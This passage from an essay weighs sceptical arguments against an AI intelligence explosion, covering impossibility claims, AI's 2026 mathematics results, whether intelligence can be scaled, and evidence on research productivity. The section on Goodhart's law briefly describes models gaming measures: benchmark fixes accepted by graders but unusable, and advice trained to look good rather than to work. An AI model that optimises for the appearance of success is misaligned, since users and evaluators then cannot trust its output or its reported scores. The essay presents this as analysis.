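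Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, had trained networks in view when they wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In outline, their argument is this:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, made up of the brain and body in constant exchange with their surroundings.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to reproduce what it does. Its parts change how they interact, its boundaries shift, and it doesn't return to earlier states, so its past behaviour is not a fair sample of its future behaviour.
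3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer will reach human-level intelligence.

On this view, better training does not help, because a trained network is a mathematical function fitted to past data. If human behaviour has no stable pattern for the function to capture, more data won't supply one.

The argument also needs the premise that a machine can have an ability only by modelling the system that already has it. This premise is doubtful. Predicting what a particular person will say next week may well be impossible, but a machine doesn't have to do that to say something intelligent. Similarly, aircraft designers built machines that fly without modelling a pigeon's muscles and nerves.

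Landgrebe and Smith can answer that flight is a single task, which engineers can specify, whereas general intelligence is the ability to cope with situations that nobody specified. This is a much better argument, but it is no longer a proof of impossibility. It has become a prediction that trained systems will fail where the world departs from their training data. Their book applied that prediction to conversation, which they thought machines could not master. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT a few months later, and people have since talked with such systems about more or less everything. Landgrebe and Smith need not accept that this is conversation in the full sense, with intentions on both sides. But an AI that merely produced everything a good research colleague would say could still contribute to an explosion. (Their claim that intelligence depends on its surroundings also supports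 a separate objection, that it cannot simply be scaled up.)

### The intractability theorem

The newest of the four arguments comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work grows so fast that no computer could solve large cases in a reasonable time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

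Their theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in idealised conditions and tries to build human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that suit situation s, and n is the size of the description of s. The fraction on the right is the chance of guessing a suitable behaviour. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, guessing works 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do a little better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some power of n. Dr Ingenia's method may even fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success also shrinks no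 faster than that.

The proof works by reduction, showing that a solution to this problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. In the other problem, someone receives strings of n binary digits, with each string labelled 0 or 1, and must work out which of two cases holds. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If Dr Ingenia had a method that worked on any source of data, she could run it on these strings and test the program it produced. The first case would hold if the program beat a coin toss, and the second if it did not. But the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, given the standard assumption that no fast method exists for a large family of notoriously hard problems. So no method like Dr Ingenia's exists.

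If the theorem covers human behaviour, it rules out rough approximations of human cognition as well as perfect copies, because its bar is already far below what anyone would call a rough approximation. The objection therefore can't be answered by saying that engineers need only a rough approximation.

The theorem may not cover human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the source of the examples changes during the argument. In the informal account they come from people, but in the proof they may come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources that nobody could learn from, such as a cryptographic function that scrambles its input beyond recovery. The theorem therefore establishes that no learning method works on every such source, and computer scientists have known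 something like that since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one highly structured source, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that it is among the hard ones.

Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. The proof works exactly as before, and so "proves" that no machine can learn to label the photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The low bar that answered the reply about approximation strengthens this objection to the theorem, because it implies that a network could not do even slightly better than guessing.

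The theorem is a worst-case result. Guerzhoy compares its use here to calling one logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are hard in general. Many of those puzzles are easy because of their structure. A learning method can also have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, that suits the data it learns from. Networks designed for images have a bias that suits natural photographs, which is why they learned from ImageNet when an unbiased search would have been hopeless.

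Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains the hard cases, since people can follow any procedure you give them. Guerzhoy doubts that people can. Their working memory is small, so they use pen and paper for anything long, and once the written steps are part of the data, the procedure becomes easier to learn. Most of the procedures people actually follow may also be ones somebody has already written code for. None of this shows that human-level AI is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't say it does.

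A repaired theorem would still apply only to making a machine intelligent by having it learn from examples of what people do. AI systems can also learn by trying things and checking the results. For example, a system can attempt a proof and check whether it is correct, which doesn't depend on whether a human would have written it.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

The simplest version of the view that machines cannot be intelligent is that they never originate anything. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Mathematics is a good test of this claim because its answers can be checked and an AI cannot copy the solution to a famous unsolved problem from its training data.

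The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof not as an ordinary paper but as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

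The next day the maintainers of Lean and its library of standard mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checking programs accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis.

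Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they can never accept a false result, which addresses the worry that Lean's own logic might contain a flaw. That proof relies on set theory, a system outside the checkers. Gödel's second theorem would lead one to expect this, since a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. But the mathematicians who rely on the proof haven't proved that set theory is consistent. They trust it because it has served them well, which is what Lucas called informal grounds.

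Alpöge contributed substantially to the discovery. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A sceptic could therefore credit the originality to a human, but this is harder to do for the results OpenAI had published on 6 October. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company produced almost all of those 372 results by giving a single AI agent a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent were full solutions to open problems and another 27 per cent solved special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.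 The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that in total from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year.

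In the summer of 2026, sceptics could still explain AI's successes in mathematics by arguing that a single counterexample refutes a general statement, and that a fast, tireless machine might stumble on one without much insight. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed in August that AI's most famous results were almost all counterexamples, though models could also find hard proofs. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted the results of that time into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

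Gowers also warned that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. The mathematician Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some threshold is the sum of three primes. Formally, one could call that threshold a counterexample to the claim that no such threshold exists, but nobody would, because all the difficulty lay in proving something about every odd number above it.

The later figures count against the sceptics' explanation. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, so searching for a counterexample could never have settled it.

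The other half of the sceptical reading, that AI applies known techniques, has held up better, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometrical object with one from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding this trick, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. If using a known trick where no expert had thought to use it isn't original, then much of human mathematics isn't original either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise credits the October papers with "clever new ideas".

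So the claim that machines cannot do original mathematics is false. The results also count against Dreyfus's view that proving hard theorems, like playing good chess, takes a specifically human sense of which lines are worth following. Trained networks have evidently acquired such a sense, or something that serves the same function.

The results do not refute several other claims. Lucas never denied that machines might be better mathematicians than people in almost every respect, and Lean still has unprovable Gödel statements. Landgrebe and Smith can point out that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open world they were writing about. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns human-like cognition, and a machine need not be human-like to prove theorems. The results also give no evidence on whether Claude is conscious or understands what it proved. Searle would have said that producing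 17 million lines of correct symbols does not amount to understanding them.

For a time, mathematicians had a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and knew it was true, but could not yet say why the proof worked. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that tries to explain the argument in the ordinary language of number theory. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright, because those parts of the proof still existed only in Lean.

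Someone who holds that Claude understands nothing must therefore accept that a machine can settle the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it. It is then hard to argue that a lack of understanding would stop a machine from finding a better way to train AI models. A critic who thinks an intelligence explosion can't start must name an ability that AI research requires and machines lack, such as choosing which questions are worth asking or judging results that no program can check. Machines do have weaknesses of this kind, but whether those weaknesses will last is an empirical question that none of the four arguments answers.

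## The view that general intelligence cannot simply be scaled up

Other critics accept that machines can do original work but doubt that this ability compounds. Good's argument treats intelligence as a single quantity that a machine can use to make itself more intelligent. If intelligence is instead a collection of skills, each tied to certain problems and surroundings, a machine could become very good at designing machines without improving at much else.

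The psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust". He does not deny that machines can think, and *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) treats reasoning as a form of computation that both brains and computers can perform. The 2008 remark was a fair answer to predictions of human-level AI based on chip speeds, since a faster chip does not correct a bad program. It fits learning systems less well, because extra computing power has reliably improved their abilities. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. By their figures, ten times more training compute adds about 15 points, roughly the gap between Anthropic's best model of February 2025 and its Claude Opus 4.8 of 2026.

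### Intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a much fuller case in an essay of November 2017. Critics answered it as *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, but Chollet's own site now lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In outline, the argument is this:

1. No problem-solver is good at everything. The "no free lunch" theorem states that no method beats random guessing across all possible problems.
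2. So intelligence is always skill at particular problems. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human, which includes having a human body and upbringing.
3. Improving the brain alone therefore achieves little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't raise the output of a whole factory.
4. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. No individual could build a superhuman AI, but civilisation may.
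5. A superhuman AI will be one more contributor to civilisation, and no more able than a person to build something greater than itself.

Chollet points out that children who grow up without human contact don't develop language, and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The theorem in step 1 gives equal weight to every possible problem, nearly all of which have no pattern to find. Aaronson, who was "profoundly annoyed" by Chollet's essay, called the theorem trivial.

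Yudkowsky shows that it leaves out differences in generality by comparing rules for predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. A second rule, due to Laplace, starts with even odds. After M heads and N tails it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. On a coin with a 73 per cent chance of heads, it predicts nearly as well as the first rule within a couple of hundred flips, and it can learn any other bias too. A person is more general still, because a person also notices when heads and tails alternate. None of these predictors would beat guessing in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but we don't live in one. Step 1 is therefore true, but one mind can still be far more general than another, and human skill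 was general enough to work on the Moon.

The evidence from exceptional people is also weak. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from his life about a mind with those advantages. Yudkowsky adds that the same reasoning would imply that no human could build a rocket because the cleverest chimpanzee failed to.

Chollet could answer that humans needed culture as well as brains to reach the Moon. But chimpanzees raised in human families never learned to hold a conversation, so culture isn't enough on its own. The comparison suggests that a better brain makes an enormous difference once it has a culture to draw on. Language models have such a culture, because they train on a large part of what people have written down.

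Yudkowsky argues against step 4 by citing AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. It started with no human games, and in three days of playing against itself it surpassed everything people had learned about Go over centuries. He also cites the game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. A single agent can evidently sometimes outdo a civilisation's combined effort, and Yudkowsky asks why building AI should be an exception.

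One possible reason is that a Go program can play millions of games safely and always learns who won. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares a similar program with self-driving cars. Both improve by practising and learning from the results, but the program needed a few hours and the cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. AI research falls somewhere between the two. Its experiments run safely on computers, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot always tell whether they succeeded.

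Chollet also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers. He guesses that progress would speed up perhaps fiftyfold, and it is hard to believe that it wouldn't speed up at all. In a later interview, the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real but argues that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This view is more defensible, and it implies that an explosion would fade, not that it could never start.

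### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. He thinks the common picture of a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, humans higher up and AI about to climb past, is as mistaken as the old ladder of evolution. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly argues that if minds differ in many dimensions, "smarter than humans" means nothing. He adds an engineer's rule that no design can be best at everything, and concludes that specialised machines will always beat a general one. He expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, none of them better than humans in every respect.

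Superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, though. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, it doesn't matter how the events are weighted. The engineer's rule applies to designs with the same budget, whereas a larger budget can improve everything at once. Patel points out that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* accepts Kelly's premise that no single number captures intelligence, but keeps the term "general intelligence" for the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. On this account, even outstanding systems will sometimes make obvious mistakes, and those mistakes alone don't show that they lack general intelligence.

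Kelly grants that he could be wrong, and his list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a still greater one. His point is more damaging to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence and so requires intelligence to be a quantity. The growth equation avoids this problem by measuring algorithmic efficiency instead, but anyone who relies on it must then show what that efficiency lets a machine do.

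### Noise, missing information and slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on intelligence. Humans gained this power mostly through technology, with little biological change. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more intelligence would add much to it in most fields. Chess is an exception because human slowness is a real handicap there. In many other tasks, they think people already perform close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that remains because outcomes are partly random. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

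Physics supports part of this view. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, and that no intelligence can measure the starting point perfectly. Even large improvements in measurement extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise adds only ten days.

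Often the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone could supply it "thinkism". Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing papers, and experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies limit experiments on people, and that much of what organisations know is not written down. Institutions also change slowly. Electric power did not show up clearly in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

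All these limits are real, but they mostly concern what AI does to the rest of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Randomness in election results doesn't slow research on training methods. An AI can also often control what it cannot predict, as an autopilot does when it corrects for turbulence. A machine that far surpassed people in science and engineering would still be superintelligent by the usual definition, even if it forecast elections no better than a good human team.

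AI's economic effects so far don't settle how much intelligence is worth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, describes a debate between people who blame bottlenecks such as governance and people who think intelligence itself brings diminishing returns. Both explanations fit the survey, but only bottlenecks should ease as firms and governments adapt.

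### From delegated tasks to an explosion

In the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows one exception to the view of AI as a normal technology, a future discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement might bring. Two months later, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research was being done by AI, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near.

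Narayanan replied in September 2026 on aisnakeoil, his Substack account. He described a chain of six steps: delegating a task, automating the task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He insisted that each step is different from the next.

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in research, because people will keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. Faster work may not speed up progress either. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and researchers who all consult the same few models may end up with similar ideas. An AI that did improve itself would still face external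 limits.

The chain is a useful corrective to the idea that 26 per cent automation is a quarter of the way to an explosion. But each step could still lead to the next, even though they are different. The work between tasks is whatever AI can't yet take over, so it may shrink, and progress can accelerate while people still do some of it. Narayanan also sets aside the weak creativity and judgement of current research agents because they might soon improve.

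### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model narrow and broad capabilities separately, and show how AI research could accelerate while most other abilities do not. Greater algorithmic efficiency improves both kinds of capability, but only the narrow ones feed back into research. E, which determines whether efficiency accelerates, therefore doesn't depend on broad capabilities.

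Broad capabilities follow according to the pass-through, the percentage by which they rise when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the pass-through stays constant, they accelerate whenever efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues use the term superelasticity, here written s, for the percentage change in the pass-through itself when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate of broad capabilities equals the pass-through, which changes in proportion to A^s, multiplied by the growth rate of efficiency, which changes in proportion to A^(E−1). That product rises with A only if

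E + s > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.2, s is −0.5, the pass-through starts at one, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes | Rise in broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 80% |
| Second | 10.4 months | 51% |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 16% |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 2.6% |

After ten doublings, which take just under six years, efficiency has risen a thousandfold but broad capabilities only sevenfold. If the equations kept holding, efficiency would reach infinity after 7.7 years, while broad capabilities would never exceed about 7.4 times their starting level. When s is −0.1, the sum is 1.1, and both efficiency and broad capabilities accelerate.

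The pass-through might fall if ordinary scaling is enough to take AI past humans at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of suitable data holds AI back in other work. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless guess that the superelasticity of AI capabilities in general is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch index have risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This trend shows that the link between compute and benchmark scores has not weakened, but it doesn't show the same for economically useful work, which is how the model defines broad capabilities. The guess also depends on better algorithms helping small and large models equally, and there is evidence that they help large ones more.

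Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. Mathematics, software and computational chemistry might advance quickly while messier fields improve slowly. This would fall short of a full intelligence explosion, because the machines would not surpass people at nearly everything. But an automated researcher trying to raise a benchmark score could discover a way for models to learn from a few examples while in use, and broad capabilities would then improve quickly too.

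### Improving what is measured

To use such a discovery, the automated researchers have to recognise it, which means distinguishing a model that is better in general from one that merely scores better. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that they can't do this from inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

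Reed's clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. The software's human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted, so a company can raise its score without producing more usable repairs. Most other kinds of work don't have a test even this good. Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't very good at the game, and Reed blames training that rewards advice for looking good rather than for winning. In business, the only real test is whether customers buy. Reed argues that no simulation can replace customers, because their preferences become known only when they choose.

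Cindy Wu raises the same difficulty in challenging Patel. In the post Patel quotes, Wu adds that mistakes in defining a measure are expensive to fix later.

Patel's list of existing measures only partly answers this. Prediction error on unseen text is hard to fake, but a model might very accurately predict the text of a book about running a company and still be unable to run one. The speed at which an AI masters an unfamiliar video game is a better measure here, because it tests learning rather than stored knowledge. But much valuable work has nothing comparable to a game's rules and score, or to a computer's check of a mathematical proof.

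Patel's stronger argument is that general learning methods improve results on many measures at once. Researchers can therefore guard against Goodhart's law by training towards some tests and keeping others back. A trick that exploits a flaw in one coding test is unlikely to improve translation, mathematics and unfamiliar games as well, so if all of them improve, the gain is probably real. The transformer and the reasoning models both passed a check of this kind when they proved useful far beyond the tasks researchers had developed them for.

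It is less clear how well skills learned through recent training methods transfer to other areas. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where an engineer typically spends a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure. AI companies would have little reason to pay for such work if skill in one area carried over easily to others. Reed also notes that Patel himself once took the companies' efforts to build in skills one by one as a hint that they expected models to keep generalising poorly.

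Comparing tests with one another also can't reveal a weakness they all share. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that much of the recent progress in code and mathematics came from training that rewards answers a program can check. Models trained this way do well on tests of the same kind, but that doesn't show they have gained the other abilities that self-improvement requires. Salvaggio describes a 2026 study that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished AI papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but failed at the rest, persisting with approaches that were plainly not working instead of starting again.

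This failure matters more than a failure to run a company would, because it happened in AI research. If judging when to abandon an idea is one of the abilities that improve slowly, E will be lower and even the narrow acceleration may not occur. Patel expects AI to make up for poor judgement by trying thousands of ideas, but that can work only where reliable scores can identify the best ones. Such scores are often available in pre-training but seldom for open-ended work.

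Proponents could answer that an AI needs only one general skill, learning quickly on the job, and could acquire the others once it was deployed. Reed doubts that researchers could identify the best learning method without testing candidates on a wide range of real problems. This doubt is reasonable but not conclusive, because translation alone was a sufficient test to identify the transformer, a method that worked almost everywhere.

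Reed expects superintelligence to come through deployment, as companies put models to work, see where they fail and collect the data to correct them. This would slow the feedback loop, because AI would improve across the economy only as fast as firms and customers supplied it with problems, unless automated researchers first found a method of learning that needed much less practice.

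## The view that each improvement is harder to find than the last

Automated researchers might find a better method of learning, recognise it and put it to use, yet take much longer to find the next one. This objection doesn't depend on what intelligence is, and economists have decades of data from other fields that bear on it. In the growth equation, the objection is that E is below one or soon will be.

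### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves named this idea the "complexity brake". They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by 2045. Kurzweil relied on a "law of accelerating returns", by which the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. In their reply, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves argued that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

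AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast chips. Engineers could get that software by understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, and the growing difficulty of finding each improvement is a reason not to expect one.

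Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book he was criticising. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, gave a better answer, that people can model a system without understanding it. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but the point applies even better to the third route, which engineers went on to take. They trained networks that nobody fully understands, so the brake on neuroscience did little to slow AI.

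Improvements could still become harder to find in AI research itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes this pattern in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. It says over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, because each change has to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, and it concerns refining a single model. The next model may use a better method that makes most of that refinement unnecessary.

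### Milestones and patents

Other critics point out that many self-reinforcing processes follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it approaches a limit. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites a well-known model from 1960 that fitted the growth of world population but projected an infinite population by 2026, compared with an actual population of a little over eight billion.

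The physicist Theodore Modis has looked for an S-curve in technological change as a whole. In 2002 he compiled 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains how he scored them. He treats all the milestones as equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the wait until the next one. The complexity added is therefore

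ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the same for every milestone and ΔT is the wait. Milestones that crowd together score higher.

Kurzweil had used the same 28 milestones as evidence for a singularity. An exponential and an S-curve fit them about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest point. But the exponential predicted five more milestones between 2009 and 2021, whereas the S-curve predicted one in 2033 and another in 2078. In a 2021 talk, Modis said that no new milestone had appeared in two decades.

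Modis has since changed his mind about that. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet or the printing press. It came 10 years earlier than his S-curve had predicted and 14 years later than the exponential curve had predicted. He expects the next such milestone around 2050.

The exponential has clearly done worse, since it predicted five milestones and Modis counts one. But his S-curve is not much better supported. In the original fit, complexity peaked at the last milestone in the list, and in the 2025 fit it again peaks almost at the last one. A peak that moves later when new data are added is weak evidence that progress has peaked. AI's score also depends on the date of the next milestone, which nobody knows. If something equally important happened in 2030, AI's score would be about four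 times what the curve predicts. People also have to choose the milestones, now with help from AI. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 entries behind the 2025 study, and Modis then checked and edited them.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, applied the S-curve to AI. It predicted that generative AI would level off well short of superhuman ability until researchers added capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration. Reasoning models soon added some of these, and progress continued. The essay had allowed for this by expecting a series of S-curves, but a long enough series can rise as high as an exponential curve.

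The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) that technology was approaching its limits. He divided the number of important innovations in a historical list by world population, and the number of American patents by American population. The first ratio peaked in 1873 and the second in 1915.

Patents are a poor measure of whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. When believers in acceleration cited them, Chollet objected in *The Singularity is not coming* that they measure how many people work in a field. A patent count also gives the transistor and a new kind of hairpin equal weight. Historians may take decades to recognise which innovations mattered, so the list of innovations makes the recent past look unproductive. Huebner divided by total population, so his ratios don't show how much research each new idea required.

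### How economists measure research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage rise in, for example, crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip. For the whole economy, it is the rise in total factor productivity, which is how much output a given amount of labour and capital produces. The number of researchers is calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that it also reflects laboratories and equipment.

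The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held for decades, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by almost half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

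Thorstad cites similar declines in drug and agricultural research. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A 5 per cent improvement added 175 transistors to a leading chip in 1972 and would have added nearly six billion in 2022, so measured by transistors added, researchers would have become vastly more productive. Slate Star Codex reports that many people put this objection to Webb at a conference. He answered that a typical discovery, such as a material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller in one dimension, fits 5 per cent more of them onto a chip however many were there before.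 This is a good defence of using percentages, but it doesn't show that transistor counts are a good measure of technology. Kressel, a contributor whose view the OECD reports, agrees that doubling has become harder but doubts that it is the right thing to measure.

Progress can stay steady while research productivity falls, because growth equals research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. If productivity halves and the number of researchers doubles every 13 years, growth stays the same. Moore's law held because the number of researchers kept rising as their productivity fell.

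The same figures show why the decline doesn't rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. This ratio, called the returns to research, or r, is far above one. Suppose chips had designed chips, and each doubling of the transistor count had doubled research effort. Only about a fifth of a doubling in effort was needed to maintain the pace, so progress would have accelerated even as research productivity fell.

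The opposite is true of the whole economy. Its total factor productivity has roughly tripled since the 1930s while research effort grew 23-fold, so each doubling of effort produced about a third of a doubling in productivity. A feedback loop with returns that low would fade. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but only the economy's returns count against an explosion. Chan and colleagues use estimates of r for AI research between 1.2 and 1.9, which lie between the two cases but close to 1, the level below which a loop fades.

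### Thorstad's case

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses the economic evidence to make a general case for doubt. He grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. But he disputes that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim, so he thinks its defenders must provide extraordinary evidence.

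Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Better researchers don't solve the problem, because fishing-out is, in his words, "a feature of problems, not agents". Bottlenecks make progress harder still, because any part that engineers can't speed up limits the whole system. Energy, capital and physics also limit hardware.

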